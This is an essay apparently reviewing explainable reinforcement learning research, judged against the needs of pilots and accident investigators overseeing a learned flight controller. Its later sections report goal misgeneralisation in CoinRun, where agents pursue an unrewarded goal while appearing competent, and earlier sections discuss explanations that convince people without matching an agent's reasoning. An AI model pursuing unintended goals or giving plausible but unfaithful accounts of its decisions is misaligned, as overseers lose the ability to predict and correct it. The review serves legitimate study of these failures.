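The saliency maps added little. They may have helped people who saw frequent states to choose between agents (p = .062) and people who saw HIGHLIGHTS summaries to describe strategies in words (p = .088), but neither result was statistically significant. Even among participants who saw the maps, fewer than a third of justifications mentioned them. In preliminary studies, some people thought an agent was good because its widely spread attention suggested to them that it considered more information, when it had not yet learned what was important. A pilot could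 misread a chart of instrument readings in the same way and trust a badly trained controller because it seems to take everything into account.

In the second study, the Ms. Pac-Man experiment by Septon and colleagues, reward bars helped people identify agents' priorities. The study didn't measure trust. People who saw the bars answered more questions correctly than people who saw only HIGHLIGHTS videos, but they were no more satisfied or confident.

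The third study tested counterfactual images, which show how the screen would have had to differ for the agent to choose another action. All 81 participants who remained after exclusions saw states chosen by HIGHLIGHTS. One group saw only these states, a second also saw counterfactual images made by an older method, and a third also saw images made by Huber's method. Participants averaged 0.8 out of three points for understanding without the images, 1.18 with the older method and 1.65 with Huber's.

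This better understanding did not lead to better choices between agents. Huber suggests that people also needed to know the game well. Many players assume an agent that survives longer will score more, but an aggressive agent can win by eating ghosts for large rewards before it dies. Someone could therefore identify both strategies correctly and still choose the wrong agent. Pilots might do better because they know what a good approach looks like. They could also do worse if they expect the controller to fly as they would.

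In Huber's study, counterfactual images improved people's understanding, but people who saw them were less satisfied than people who didn't. Some complained about visual flaws in the images. Satisfaction alone would therefore have been a misleading measure of whether the explanation worked.

His comparison task is a clear improvement on asking people how much they trust an agent, but it measures only whether they can rank two agents. Someone who would trust both far too much can still pick the better one. The task also doesn't let people reject both agents and play the game themselves, whereas a pilot can turn off the autopilot and fly the plane.

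### Convincing reasons that may be false

A sentence such as "I'm lowering the nose to regain speed" leaves the user much less to interpret than a visual explanation does. Ehsan and colleagues (2019) worked on models that produce such rationales by imitating human explanations. These rationales may have no connection with the Q-values behind the agent's command.

There is a reasonable case for explanations that don't reflect how the agent actually chose its action. People explain their own actions without access to their neurons, and their colleagues find the explanations useful. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, give an example from an invented game in which a human controls a villager and an agent controls a soldier. If the villager learns that the soldier is about to cross a bridge because a skeleton is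 approaching, the villager can move closer and keep farming in safety. For this purpose, a false reason does no harm as long as the soldier does cross the bridge.

That defence works for cooperation in familiar conditions. It is much weaker when the user must decide whether to rely on the agent, because people use an agent's reasons to predict what it will do next. A pilot who is told that the controller is lowering the nose to regain speed will expect it to level off once the speed is back. If it is actually doing so to reduce a comfort penalty, it may keep descending. The rationale would be harmless on most descents but would mislead the pilot in the rare case where they needed it to predict what the controller would do.

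Huber's third study gives the defenders some support. Most of the older method's counterfactual images were wrong about the agent, because the altered screen did not make it choose the intended action. Huber expected these images to mislead people, but people who saw them scored higher for understanding than people who saw no counterfactuals. A partly false explanation can evidently contain useful information. However, the images did not improve people's choice of agent.

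Visual explanations can also be unfaithful to an agent's reasoning. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019) found it unclear whether saliency maps usefully explain agents' behaviour, although researchers often used them to do so. Huber tested several kinds of map by replacing what an agent had learned with random numbers, one layer of the network at a time. A faithful map should change when a layer is randomised. Maps from one popular method changed little when he randomised the output layer, which has the most direct effect on the agent's choice. He also warns researchers against adjusting a method until its maps look reasonable, since the maps may convince people without matching the agent's reasoning, and an end user who sees only the finished map can't detect the mismatch.

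### Do people's ratings show whether an explanation works?

Most XRL papers don't test their explanations on users. Milani and colleagues found user studies in only 16 of the 74 papers they reviewed (22%). *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that there is no consensus on how to measure explainability in RL.

The word "objective" has two meanings in this literature. In that survey and in *XRL-Bench* (2024), a set of standard tests for explanation methods, an objective evaluation involves no people. XRL-Bench measures properties such as how closely an explanation matches the agent's behaviour, partly because relying too much on human judgement may reward persuasive explanations. Gyevnar and Towers use "objective" for measurements of what people do. They also worry about persuasion, but they address it by giving people tasks with right and wrong answers instead of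 asking for opinions.

Some of Gyevnar and Towers's tasks suit developers looking for faults. Participants may predict the agent's next action, identify its overall goal, or say what would have to change for it to act differently. Each task has drawbacks. The next action can be easy to guess, and knowing it reveals little about a plan that takes hundreds of steps. Testing whether people can identify a goal requires several agents trained with different rewards. For people who work alongside an agent, Gyevnar and Towers suggest measuring the team's score, how often the human and agent get in each other's way, and how long the task takes.

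They also recommend including a group with no explanation. They would keep questionnaires, since people may refuse to use an explanation they dislike. However, they don't propose counting how often people accept good advice and reject bad advice. A team's score would reflect those decisions indirectly, but a team can also score well because the agent is good and the human never interferes.

In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) used one of these tasks. They trained four Ms. Pac-Man agents, whose goals were to eat dots, to eat energy pills and ghosts, to survive, or to lose a life as quickly as possible. One hundred people, recruited online, tried to identify the agent's goal from four kinds of explanation. They answered four questions for each kind and rated their confidence in each answer. Random guessing would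 be right 25% of the time.

| Explanation | Correct answers | Answers given confidently | Correct among confident answers | Self-rated understanding, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video of a similar moment in training | 53.0% | 68% | 57% | 3.56 |
| Rewards expected over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 45% | 37% | 3.01 |
| Sentence naming the next action | 28.7% | 55% | 28% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 47% | 24% | 3.23 |

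The table counts answers marked "confident" or "very confident" together. People were confident in nearly half their answers about saliency maps, and three-quarters of those were wrong. For each of the four goals, the most common answer after seeing a saliency map was wrong. With the sentence naming the next action, "very confident" answers were correct only 21% of the time, less often than "unconfident" ones. Only the training videos beat guessing for all four goals.

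Ratings of understanding were no better a guide to performance. People rated the sentence almost as highly as the video, although they did far worse with it. They gave the lowest rating to the chart and description of expected rewards, which produced the second-best results. That result calls for caution because it came mostly from the agent that was trying to lose a life. Participants could identify this agent from the minus sign, since it was the only one that expected negative rewards.

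Towers and colleagues acknowledge most of the study's weaknesses. Some participants found the instructions or explanations confusing, there were no attention checks during the main questions, and there were only four questions per explanation. There was no group without an explanation, although the sentence naming the next action is close to the minimal baseline that Gyevnar and Towers suggest. The task also favoured explanations of the agent's future over explanations of a single action. These weaknesses don't excuse the overconfidence, because an explanation that doesn't suit the question should leave people unsure of their answers, and these explanations often didn't.

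Most participants in these studies were online workers, and most of the agents played old video games. The workers had little to lose by trusting a bad Pacman agent, and many knew less about the game than a pilot knows about flying. An experienced pilot might notice that an explanation makes no sense, or might accept one too readily because it sounds familiar. For this reason, the MAHALO project planned to test air traffic controllers' understanding and acceptance separately.

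A simulator test with pilots would have to count needless takeovers as well as the errors that pilots catch. The controller's faults would also have to be fairly common, or the researchers would see too few to compare pilots with and without the explanation. But pilots who meet a fault on every fifth approach will soon start watching for the next one. In service, a certified controller might fly correctly for years, and pilots would read its explanation thousands of times when nothing was wrong. They may have stopped paying attention to it by the time a fault occurs, even if it helped pilots who were watching for faults catch them in a short experiment.

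## Does an explanation give the real cause of an action?

Different explanations of the same action can all be right because they answer different causal questions. For example, a pitch controller might push an aircraft's nose down at 600 feet on an approach. One explanation might be that the airspeed reading has just dropped from 130 to 110 knots, which identifies the input that changed the controller's choice. Another might be that lowering the nose lets the aircraft regain speed, which describes the action's effect. A third might be that the controller stalled thousands of times in the simulator at similar readings and lost reward each time, which describes how training produced the policy.

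A false sensor reading can still be the real cause of an action. If ice has blocked an aircraft's airspeed sensor, the low reading causes the command to lower the nose, even though the aircraft isn't slow and the command only makes it lose height.

A pilot is most likely to ask what the action will do, because the decision to take over depends on what the aircraft does next. When a command makes no sense, the pilot also needs to know which input triggered it, since a faulty reading is a good reason to switch the controller off. An accident investigator can already see the command's results in the flight data, and will want to know which input triggered it and then how training led the controller to respond that way. The review behind the five goals defines causality in terms of causal relations among variables in a dataset, which neither the pilot nor the investigator is asking about.

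### Which inputs changed the choice?

To make saliency maps, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, blurred the game screen one small patch at a time. If the patch contains the ball, the agent can no longer tell exactly where the ball is. A program measures how far the agent's output moves and colours the patch accordingly:

$$S(i,j)=\tfrac{1}{2}\left\lVert u(I)-u(I'_{ij})\right\rVert^{2}$$

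Here $I$ is the original screen, $I'_{ij}$ is the screen with a blur centred on position $(i,j)$, and $u$ is the list of raw scores, one per action, that the network converts into probabilities.

The best evidence for these saliency maps comes from an experiment with a planted fault. Greydanus and colleagues trained agents to copy an expert player and added "hint pixels" to the screen that showed the expert's most likely move. A second set of agents saw random values in the same place. Both sets played at or above human level, and the researchers couldn't tell them apart by watching them play. But the saliency maps clearly showed that the first set, unlike the second, concentrated on the hints.

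Thirty-one students then watched one agent of each kind play Breakout, a game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. The share who picked the agent without hints as having the more robust strategy rose from 35.5% before they saw the maps to 58.1% with the maps. Everyone saw the plain videos first, so a second look at the game may explain some of the improvement.

A bright patch doesn't always mean that the input affected the choice. Imagine that a program hides one instrument reading at a time from the pitch controller, with these invented scores:

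| | Lower the nose | Hold | Raise | Saliency | Chosen action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All readings visible | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | | Lower |
| Airspeed hidden | 4.0 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 6.00 | Lower |
| Rotation rate hidden | 1.4 | 1.6 | 0.5 | 0.36 | Hold |

The probabilities depend only on the gaps between the scores. Hiding the airspeed raises every score by 2, so it has no effect on the choice, yet airspeed gets almost 17 times the saliency of the reading that does affect the choice. Greydanus and colleagues used the raw scores because they gave sharper maps than the probabilities. Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, point out a related ambiguity in agents that choose by Q-values, because these values reflect both how good the situation is and how good each action is in it. An input can therefore get high saliency because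 it indicates that the agent is in trouble, even if it has no effect on which action the agent chooses.

### Testing the stories people tell about the maps

People who see that an agent responded to one patch of the screen usually go on to infer why it acted as it did. Greydanus and colleagues studied a Pong agent that regularly beat the built-in opponent with an unreturnable shot. From watching it play, they thought it lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed at the top. Saliency maps showed that the agent attended to little besides its own paddle while setting up the shot, so they concluded that it had learned a fixed routine that worked because the opponent always moved the same way. This is plausible, and a researcher could test it by changing how the opponent moves.

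Such tests were rare. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* collected 46 claims about agents' behaviour from 11 papers that used saliency maps. Forty of them offered an explanation of what the agent had learned, and only three came with further experimental evidence. Some could not be tested, such as the claim that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy.

The researchers then ran their own tests, using versions of Atari games in which they could move any object. When they moved a brick, the game redrew the screen correctly, so the agent saw a situation that made sense. Blurring a patch, by contrast, can produce a screen that the game could never display.

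Saliency maps don't support the well-known claim that Breakout agents learn a general strategy of digging a tunnel through the bricks and aiming the ball at it. The maps do highlight the tunnel, but if the agent had learned to recognise tunnels in general, they should highlight a tunnel elsewhere in much the same way. When researchers shifted the bricks sideways, the saliency around the tunnel grew or faded depending on the tunnel's position. The agent may have learned something about tunnels in only one part of the screen.

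In Amidar, saliency maps often highlighted the displayed score as strongly as the player's character. The researchers reset the score at intervals, replaced it with random numbers, froze it or made it count down. These changes hurt the agent's play to different degrees, typically because it died early, so the score affected its behaviour. But the maps looked much the same throughout, and correlations between the change in reward and the change in saliency ranged from only 0.041 to 0.274. Someone relying on the maps could not have told which changes to the score hurt the agent's play.

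The last explanation the researchers tested was that the Amidar agent watched nearby enemies to avoid them, which looked true on video. Over 1,000 frames, they found no consistent link between an enemy's distance and its saliency, and moving enemies closer had almost no effect.

The researchers concluded that saliency maps are useful for suggesting hypotheses, which someone then has to test. This suits an investigator, who can rerun the controller on the recorded inputs with a different airspeed reading and see whether the command changes. A pilot has no time to run this test and would see only the map.

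### Agents that rely on the wrong input

An agent can perform perfectly in training while relying on something that merely accompanies the real cause, a problem researchers call causal confusion. *ReCCoVER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2022) opens with the example of a medical system that assigns urgent care to patients with arm pain, because arm pain often accompanies a heart attack. The system then sends a patient with a minor arm injury to emergency care. Similarly, a pitch controller that had climbed steeply only at full thrust might use thrust as a sign of how steeply it was climbing.

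ReCCoVER looks for this fault before anyone puts the agent to use. It works in four steps:

1. It finds critical states, which it defines as those the agent values more highly than any state it could move to next. These usually come just before a large reward.
2. In each critical state, it forces one input to take an unusual value. This breaks the input's usual connection with the others.
3. It runs the agent from there for a few steps and records the reward.
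4. It does the same with other policies, each trained without access to certain inputs.

The agent may fail after the change because the task has become impossible. The last step is to test a policy that never saw the suspect input. If that policy succeeds where the agent fails, the task was possible and the agent was probably wrongly relying on that input.

Gajcin and Dusparic tested ReCCoVER on a simulated car that had learned to copy the vehicle ahead. The car behaved well as long as that vehicle obeyed the traffic light. When ReCCoVER made the other vehicle drive through a red light, the car followed it. A policy without information about what the other vehicle was doing stopped correctly. That policy would be dangerous in other situations, because a driver needs to know when the vehicle ahead is braking. The right inputs therefore depend on the situation, and a single list of "important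 features" for the whole policy would hide this.

In a taxi game, ReCCoVER flagged four of 16 critical states, the four in which the taxi was about to drop off its passenger. The researchers had trained the taxi to ignore the destination and rely on a description of the passenger, so they knew what the method should find. They have not yet shown that it can find a fault that wasn't introduced on purpose.

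ReCCoVER's choice of critical states is a poor fit for aviation. A controller's expected reward is low near a stall, so ReCCoVER might never test it there. The number of extra policies is also a problem. Five inputs have 32 possible subsets and 20 have more than a million, although one network can learn many of the policies together. Gajcin and Dusparic avoided this problem by choosing three or four subsets by hand, and they also had to work out themselves which parts of the task each fault affected. They describe the work as exploratory and aim it at developers. A certifier could still ask a manufacturer for this kind of test, and would learn more from a demonstrated failure at low thrust than from a map that highlights the thrust reading.

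### What would have had to differ?

Counterfactual explanations, like the altered game screens in Huber's third study, can also give advice. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2022) uses the example of a rejected loan applicant who wants to know what to change so that the bank's system accepts the application next time. A good answer involves few changes and uses terms the applicant already knows, which makes counterfactuals attractive for end users.

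Methods for explaining classifiers usually look for the smallest change in the input that changes the output. For an agent, the smallest change may be useless. An aircraft with one failed engine can have the same height, speed and pitch as one with two working engines and differ in a single reading. The pilot may learn that the controller would have climbed with both engines running, but the pilot can't restore the failed engine. Conversely, a state that differs in several readings can be easy to reach, since a few seconds of descent changes them all.

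Gajcin and Dusparic (2023), in *RACCER*, therefore search for a sequence of actions that leads from the present state to one where the agent would make the desired choice. They score each sequence with a loss, and lower is better:

$$L=\alpha R+\beta F+\gamma S$$

$R$ is the number of actions, scaled between 0 and 1. $F$ is one minus the probability that the agent itself would take those actions. $S$ is the share of simulated runs in which the agent does not make the desired choice at the end. This can happen because a gust or another chance event disrupts the plan. The weights $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ set how much each part counts.

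The table shows how the parts trade off in an example where a pilot asks why the controller isn't raising the nose. It compares two invented sequences with equal weights and a limit of 20 actions.

| Sequence | Chance that the agent would follow it | Runs ending in "raise" | R | F | S | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 actions | 10% | 9 of 10 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| 6 actions | 60% | 8 of 10 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

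RACCER would show the longer sequence. The shorter one is quicker and slightly more certain, but this controller would hardly ever fly that way, so showing it would mislead the pilot about how the agent behaves.

The program finds candidate states by building a tree. The present state is the root and each branch is an action. The program repeatedly extends branches that look promising and occasionally tries ones it has rarely tried. After 300 rounds, it discards every state in which the agent would not make the desired choice and returns the remaining state with the lowest loss.

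RACCER found an answer about 75% of the time in one small grid game and about 81% in another. Many of the failures were reasonable, because a well-trained agent would never have taken the action the question was about. This was the reason for 80 of the 123 failures in the first game. Similarly, a pilot who asks why the controller didn't dive at the runway might get no answer, although it would help to know that the controller would never do that there.

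Gajcin and Dusparic compared RACCER with GANterfactual-RL, the method that produced the best images in Huber's third study. The 121 participants who passed the attention checks studied an agent's counterfactuals, then predicted its actions in new states without help. Those who had seen RACCER's counterfactuals were right 76.19% of the time, against 70.94% for those who had seen GANterfactual-RL's (p = 0.0185, one-tailed). GANterfactual-RL was built for images, so a grid game may have put it at a disadvantage. The study also had no group without counterfactuals.

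The advantage disappeared when participants had to choose between two agents, one that kept costs low and one that finished quickly. The RACCER group chose correctly 53.17% of the time and the other group 58.62%, where guessing would give 50%. The groups also did not differ in how trustworthy they found the explanations. As in Huber's study, knowing better what an agent would do next did little to help people choose between agents.

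The applicant in the loan example can act on the advice, but RACCER's sequences consist of the agent's actions, not the pilot's. If the pitch controller only moves the elevator, the sequence will contain only elevator movements, while the pilot may want to know what to do with the thrust or the flaps. RACCER also needs to try out actions in the environment, as Saulières notes. In aviation this means a simulator, and a counterfactual that is reachable there may not be reachable in the real aircraft.

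An investigator would usually rather know what would have had to happen earlier for the controller to act differently. RACCER originally worked only forward in time, but *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026) describes a later variant, RACCER-Rewind, that changes the agent's past instead.

### Tracing an action to its effects

A program needs a model of how the world works to tell a pilot what an action will cause. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019) built on structural causal models. These represent the world as variables joined by arrows from cause to effect, with an equation that calculates each variable from its causes. Madumal and colleagues attached an action to every arrow, because in their setting one variable affects another only when the agent acts, and called the result an action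 influence model.

Their main example is an agent for StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players build bases and armies. Their simplified version has four actions and nine variables. A person first draws the graph. One arrow runs from the number of workers $W$ to the number of supply depots $S$ and is labelled with the action "build a supply depot", $A_s$. Other arrows run from supply depots and barracks to the size of the army, and from the size of the army to enemy units and buildings destroyed, which earn the reward.

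The program then fits the equations while the agent trains. It stores what happened at each step and updates only the equations that belong to the action the agent took. After the agent builds a depot, for instance, the program adjusts

$$S=F_{S,A_s}(W)$$

to predict the number of depots better. Any standard regression method will do, and a straight-line fit was usually good enough.

To answer a "why" question, the program follows the arrows from the action to the reward. The full chain could be long, so the answer includes only the variable the action changes directly, the last variables before the reward, and the reward. For a "why not" question, the program also works out the chain for the action the user expected and reports where the two chains differ.

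A user might ask "Why not build barracks?" when the agent has just chosen to build a supply depot. The agent has 12 workers, one supply depot, two barracks and an army of 22, and it has destroyed ten units and seven buildings. The program uses its equations to work out the best conditions for building barracks, which are the same except that there are three supply depots. It takes this difference as the reason, and a template turns it into a sentence saying that building a supply depot is more desirable because it gives more supply depots, and the goal is to destroy more units and buildings.

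The sentence leaves out the most useful detail, that the agent would be expected to build barracks once it had three depots. It also describes how the game works more than how the agent decides, because the agent doesn't use the graph to choose actions. If the agent had built the depot because of a training error, the answer to a "why" question would have been the same sensible chain from depots to victory. A reward difference explanation compares the values that the agent itself added up, but it can't show the user how those rewards will come about.

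### Did the causal answers help people?

Madumal and colleagues recruited 120 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and divided them into four equal groups. The first group watched the agent play without explanations. The second was told which variables an action was likely to increase. The third got causal answers at the level described above, and the fourth got causal answers that broke the agent's actions into finer steps.

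Participants watched five 15-second clips, and those in the groups with explanations could ask as many "why" and "why not" questions as they liked. All participants then watched eight new clips and predicted what the agent would do next. A correct prediction earned two points and "I don't know" earned one, for a maximum of 16.

| Group | Average score | Compared with no explanation |
|---|---|---|
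| No explanation | 8.53 | |
| Relevant variables | 8.97 | p = 0.930 |
| Causal answers | 10.90 | p = 0.006 |
| Detailed causal answers | 10.20 | p = 0.097 |

The group given causal answers also predicted better than the group given relevant variables (p = 0.034), but adding detail didn't help. The gain from causal answers was modest. The averages hardly changed when the researchers gave no points for "I don't know", so the group with causal answers got about 5.5 of the eight predictions right and the group without explanations got about 4.2.

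People rated the causal answers as more complete, satisfying and sufficient than the lists of relevant variables. They did not rate the causal answers significantly higher for helping them understand, although their predictions suggest they understood more.

Madumal and colleagues had also expected people who understood the agent better to trust it more. Participants rated their confidence in the agent and how reliable, predictable and safe it seemed, but none of these four ratings differed significantly between the groups. The researchers suggest that trust needs more interaction, or that their agent may not have been a trustworthy player. If it wasn't, it is a point in the explanation's favour that it didn't raise people's trust in the agent.

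Before the study, the researchers tested, without human participants, whether the models could predict agents' actions. The predictions were right 94.7% of the time in StarCraft II and up to 86% in a simple pole-balancing task, but only about 57% for a two-legged walking robot. The robot's motors accept any value in a continuous range, which the model can't handle accurately. Aircraft controls do too, so the StarCraft result is weak evidence that the model could predict a flight controller's actions.

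The hand-drawn graph may be less of a problem in aviation than elsewhere, because engineers know a great deal about what affects what in an aircraft. Madumal and colleagues argue that people can specify the direction of the arrows more easily than a full model of the environment, and can check the arrows against data. But their graph can't contain loops, and flying involves many. For example, raising the nose slows the aircraft, and a slower aircraft needs a higher nose to stay level. An engineer would have to draw separate variables for successive moments, which makes the graph larger and the answers harder to read. The answers will also be incomplete if an arrow is missing. For instance, no answer will mention ice if the graph doesn't connect ice on the wings to lift.

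### Learning the graph from data

Later researchers tried to avoid having a person draw the arrows in the causal graph. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model*, Yu, Ruan and Xing (2023) had a program learn the arrows together with the equations, then traced an action's long-term effects along the learned chains. Their method can also handle continuous actions.

In *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Kekić, Schneider and colleagues (2025) experiment on the agent by adding small random changes to its actions and measuring how these affect the total reward. From the results they learn a much simpler causal model that responds to changes in approximately the same way as the full system. They tried this on a pendulum and on a robot that plays table tennis, and report that it revealed biases and failures in trained agents.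 Because the changes are random, nothing else in the environment can have prompted them, so their effects are good evidence of causation. Engineers could test a pitch controller this way in a simulator, but could not safely do so with passengers on board.

In *CausalXRL*, Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026) object to attaching actions to arrows at all. In a strategy game, an arrow from attacking units to the enemy's base shows only what anyone can see on the screen. They wanted to show strategy, such as whether producing one kind of unit holds back the enemy's production of another. Their program records the number of units of each type. For each pair of variables, it estimates how much a change in one would alter the next change in the other, with the remaining variables held fixed. It draws an arrow only if at least 97.5% of the estimates fall on the same side of zero.

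In a simplified version of the strategy game MicroRTS, the learned model predicted the agent's actions 86.0% of the time, compared with 80.3% for a decision tree. The tree did better on pole balancing, at 94.1% against 91.4%. Eight experienced strategy-game players who tried the system made eight correct predictions out of eight with the causal graphs and four out of eight without them. Their average trust ratings were above 4 out of 5. Zhang and colleagues call the player study exploratory, and no group was large enough for a statistical test. One player needed help reading a loop between two kinds of unit, which he first took for a contradiction.

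When a program learns the arrows, nobody has to know them in advance, but the user still depends on them being right. Experts chose the variables for CausalXRL, and the program can't draw an arrow to something that isn't on their list. The method also assumes that no unrecorded factor affects both variables in a pair. Many things in a game happen at about the same stage, so Zhang and colleagues had to add elapsed time as a variable to stop the program from drawing false arrows between them. In flight data, a gust can change the airspeed reading and jolt the passengers at once. If nobody recorded the gusts, the program may wrongly draw an arrow from the change in airspeed to the jolt.

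Even complete data may not reveal the real cause of an action. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that several causal graphs could often have produced the same observations. Researchers choose among them by assuming that the true one is simple. Experiments narrow the choice, and the strength of Kekić and colleagues' approach is that it uses them. They also prove that for one class of models, exactly one solution perfectly matches the full system's responses, but an engineer would have to show that an aircraft and its controller belong to that class.

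Checks on learned causal models are often too easy to pass. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that explanations from a learned causal model varied 82% less across similar states than explanations that assigned importance at random. Almost any method should beat random assignment, and consistent explanations can still be wrong if the causal graph is wrong.

Zhang and colleagues say that their graphs describe how the agent behaves but do not recover its internal reasoning. Such a description may be enough for a pilot who wants to know what will happen next. But an investigator who wants to know why the controller reacted to a blocked sensor would have to test the controller itself.

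### What in training produced the policy?

Suppose the investigator has established that the low airspeed reading triggered the dive, but not why the controller responded so strongly. The most direct way to find out is to retrain the controller without some of its experience. Deshmukh and colleagues do this for agents that learn from a fixed set of recorded runs. They sort the runs into clusters of similar ones, train a new agent without each cluster in turn, and attribute a decision to one of the clusters, according to *'Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories'* (2024), a reproducibility study of their method. The reasoning, as *TREX* (2026) summarises it, is that if the behaviour changes, the missing runs were responsible.

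Grouping the runs into clusters saves time, but the program still has to train one agent per cluster. The method also works best with a fixed set of recordings. A controller that learns by flying generates its own training data, so deleting one early stall would change every later flight, and an investigator could not separate the effect of the stall from the effect of the changed flights.

*D'BEAST* (2026), a study of driving agents, avoids this problem by replaying a fixed log of the training exactly. This lets the researchers remove an experience completely, or keep it and remove only its penalty. An investigator would need to know whether the controller stops diving when the experience of a stall is removed or when only the penalty for stalling is removed, because engineers may need to change the training flights in one case and the reward in the other.

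Other methods avoid retraining by estimating how much each piece of experience pushed the network towards a decision. Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, tested several on a small language model after planting a behaviour whose source was known. As a control, he ranked the training steps only by how much they changed the network, ignoring the behaviour. This ranking found the right steps more than four times as often as chance, and in two of three training runs it did at least as well as the best method designed for the purpose. A language model is very different from a flight controller, but an investigator could run the same control before blaming an accident on a particular training flight.

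## Can the user predict the agent in new situations?

An investigator may be able to trace a fault back to the training flights after an accident, but a pilot would rather know beforehand which conditions the training left out. Of the five goals, transferability covers this need. For users, it means knowing where an agent will no longer behave as expected. Its other sense, reusing a model on another problem, concerns developers.

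Barredo Arrieta and colleagues name two audiences for transferability, data scientists and domain experts, which fits this split. Their review lists many publications under this goal, but it describes their purpose as reusing a model or improving its performance, so the long list is not evidence that researchers have studied limits.

Aviation already uses limits, such as the maximum speed in a flight manual. Under EASA's approach, a certifier would approve a learned system for the conditions that the applicant has declared, and the pilot would have to notice when the flight is about to leave those conditions. To do so, the pilot needs the limits described in terms of what is visible from the cockpit. The pilot also needs some idea of what the controller does beyond its limits, because a controller that hands back control requires different preparation from one that keeps giving wrong commands.

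A declared list of conditions contains only what somebody thought of listing, however, and an agent may depend on something else.

### The agent that ran past the coin

In the video game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and must get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on program-generated levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The agents earned 10 points for reaching the coin and none for anything else.

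The trained agents crossed new levels of this kind competently. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agents still dodged the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in new conditions but pursues a different goal from the one its designers rewarded. They distinguish it from a failure of capability, where the agent gets stuck or does nothing sensible.

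Their formal definition compares two accounts of a run $\tau$. In one, an agent is pursuing some reward $R$. In the other, a "device" $d$ is following a fixed rule that pursues nothing:

$$p_{\rm agt}(\tau)=\sum_{R}p_{\rm agt}(\tau\mid R)\,\eta_{\rm agt}(R),\qquad p_{\rm dev}(\tau)=\sum_{d}p_{\rm dev}(\tau\mid d)\,\eta_{\rm dev}(d)$$

The $\eta$ terms represent how plausible each reward or device was beforehand. Goal misgeneralisation has occurred if the agent earns little reward in the new conditions but $p_{\rm agt}$ is still larger than $p_{\rm dev}$ on average. In a small grid world, the calculation gave a probability of 0.9999 that a run to the goal's old position was goal-directed, and 0.07 for a run that got stuck. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

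A controller's failure is worse for a pilot when the controller seems competent, because the problem is harder to notice than if the nose were swinging up and down. For example, a controller that learned to land in a simulator where every runway was at sea level may have learned to raise the nose just before touchdown based on its height above the sea, which in training was the same as its height above the runway. At an airport 2,000 feet up, it could fly a steady approach and never raise the nose.

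No record of good landings in the simulator would reveal this. In CoinRun, the goals "reach the coin" and "reach the end" predict the same behaviour on every training level. Bayes' rule shows how much an observer learns from watching:

$$\frac{P(\text{coin}\mid\text{runs})}{P(\text{end}\mid\text{runs})}=\frac{P(\text{runs}\mid\text{coin})}{P(\text{runs}\mid\text{end})}\times\frac{P(\text{coin})}{P(\text{end})}$$

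If both goals predict the runs equally well, the first fraction on the right is 1, and the observer's beliefs stay the same, even after a thousand more such runs.

Asking for more variety doesn't solve the problem by itself. The training levels already varied a great deal in layout, and *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up, trained its standard agent on 100,000 of them, but the coin's position never varied. Langosco and colleagues found that the agents did far better once just 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin. A replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) spread the coins over the rightmost fifth of the level in training, and the agent then coped with coins anywhere.

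The 2% figure is not a general rule. In a maze where the agent had to find a piece of cheese, Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region in one corner and gradually enlarged the region. The agent kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large. All these remedies also require a developer who already suspects which condition to vary.

### What would an explanation have had to reveal?

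A useful explanation would have shown, before anyone moved the coin, that the agent would run to the right without it. Many of the usual methods would have failed to show this. Clips of normal play, however well a program selects them, look the same whether the agent is pursuing the coin or just running to the right. A chart of expected rewards would have had a single bar, probably labelled "coin", because there was only one reward. But the agent's value estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them in a test on 950 images.

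Attribution maps, a kind of saliency map, highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin. An alert user might have concluded that the agent was heading for the wall, which was closer to the truth but still wrong, because the maps explained the agent's critic and not the actor that chose its moves. When the researchers made the end wall passable, the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, but the actor ran through the wall all 114 times it got there. A chart of a flight controller's critic could mislead a pilot in the same way in conditions unlike those in training.

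A measure of how unfamiliar a state is, like the one in Druce and colleagues' graph, might not have warned the user either, because a network that responds little to the coin may represent a level with a moved coin much like a familiar one.

Testing the agent on one level with the coin in the middle would have shown within seconds whether it had learned to seek the coin or just to move right. Without that test, an engineer could still have reported that the coin was always at the right-hand end during training. Nobody could have predicted the agent's behavior from that fact alone, but a certifier could have used it to decide what to test. Similarly, a pilot who knows that an agent was trained only on sea-level landings has a good reason to land by hand in the mountains. But many things stay the same throughout training, including gravity, so someone who knows the task has to identify the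 few that will change in service.

### Taking the agent somewhere unfamiliar

Frost, Watkins and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories*, propose showing users what an agent does in states it would not normally visit. Their method has four steps:

1. Run the agent in its training environment and pause at a random moment.
2. Let a separate exploration policy take over for a fixed number of steps and steer towards states the agent rarely visits.
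3. Hand control back to the agent and record what it does.
4. Show the recordings to the user.

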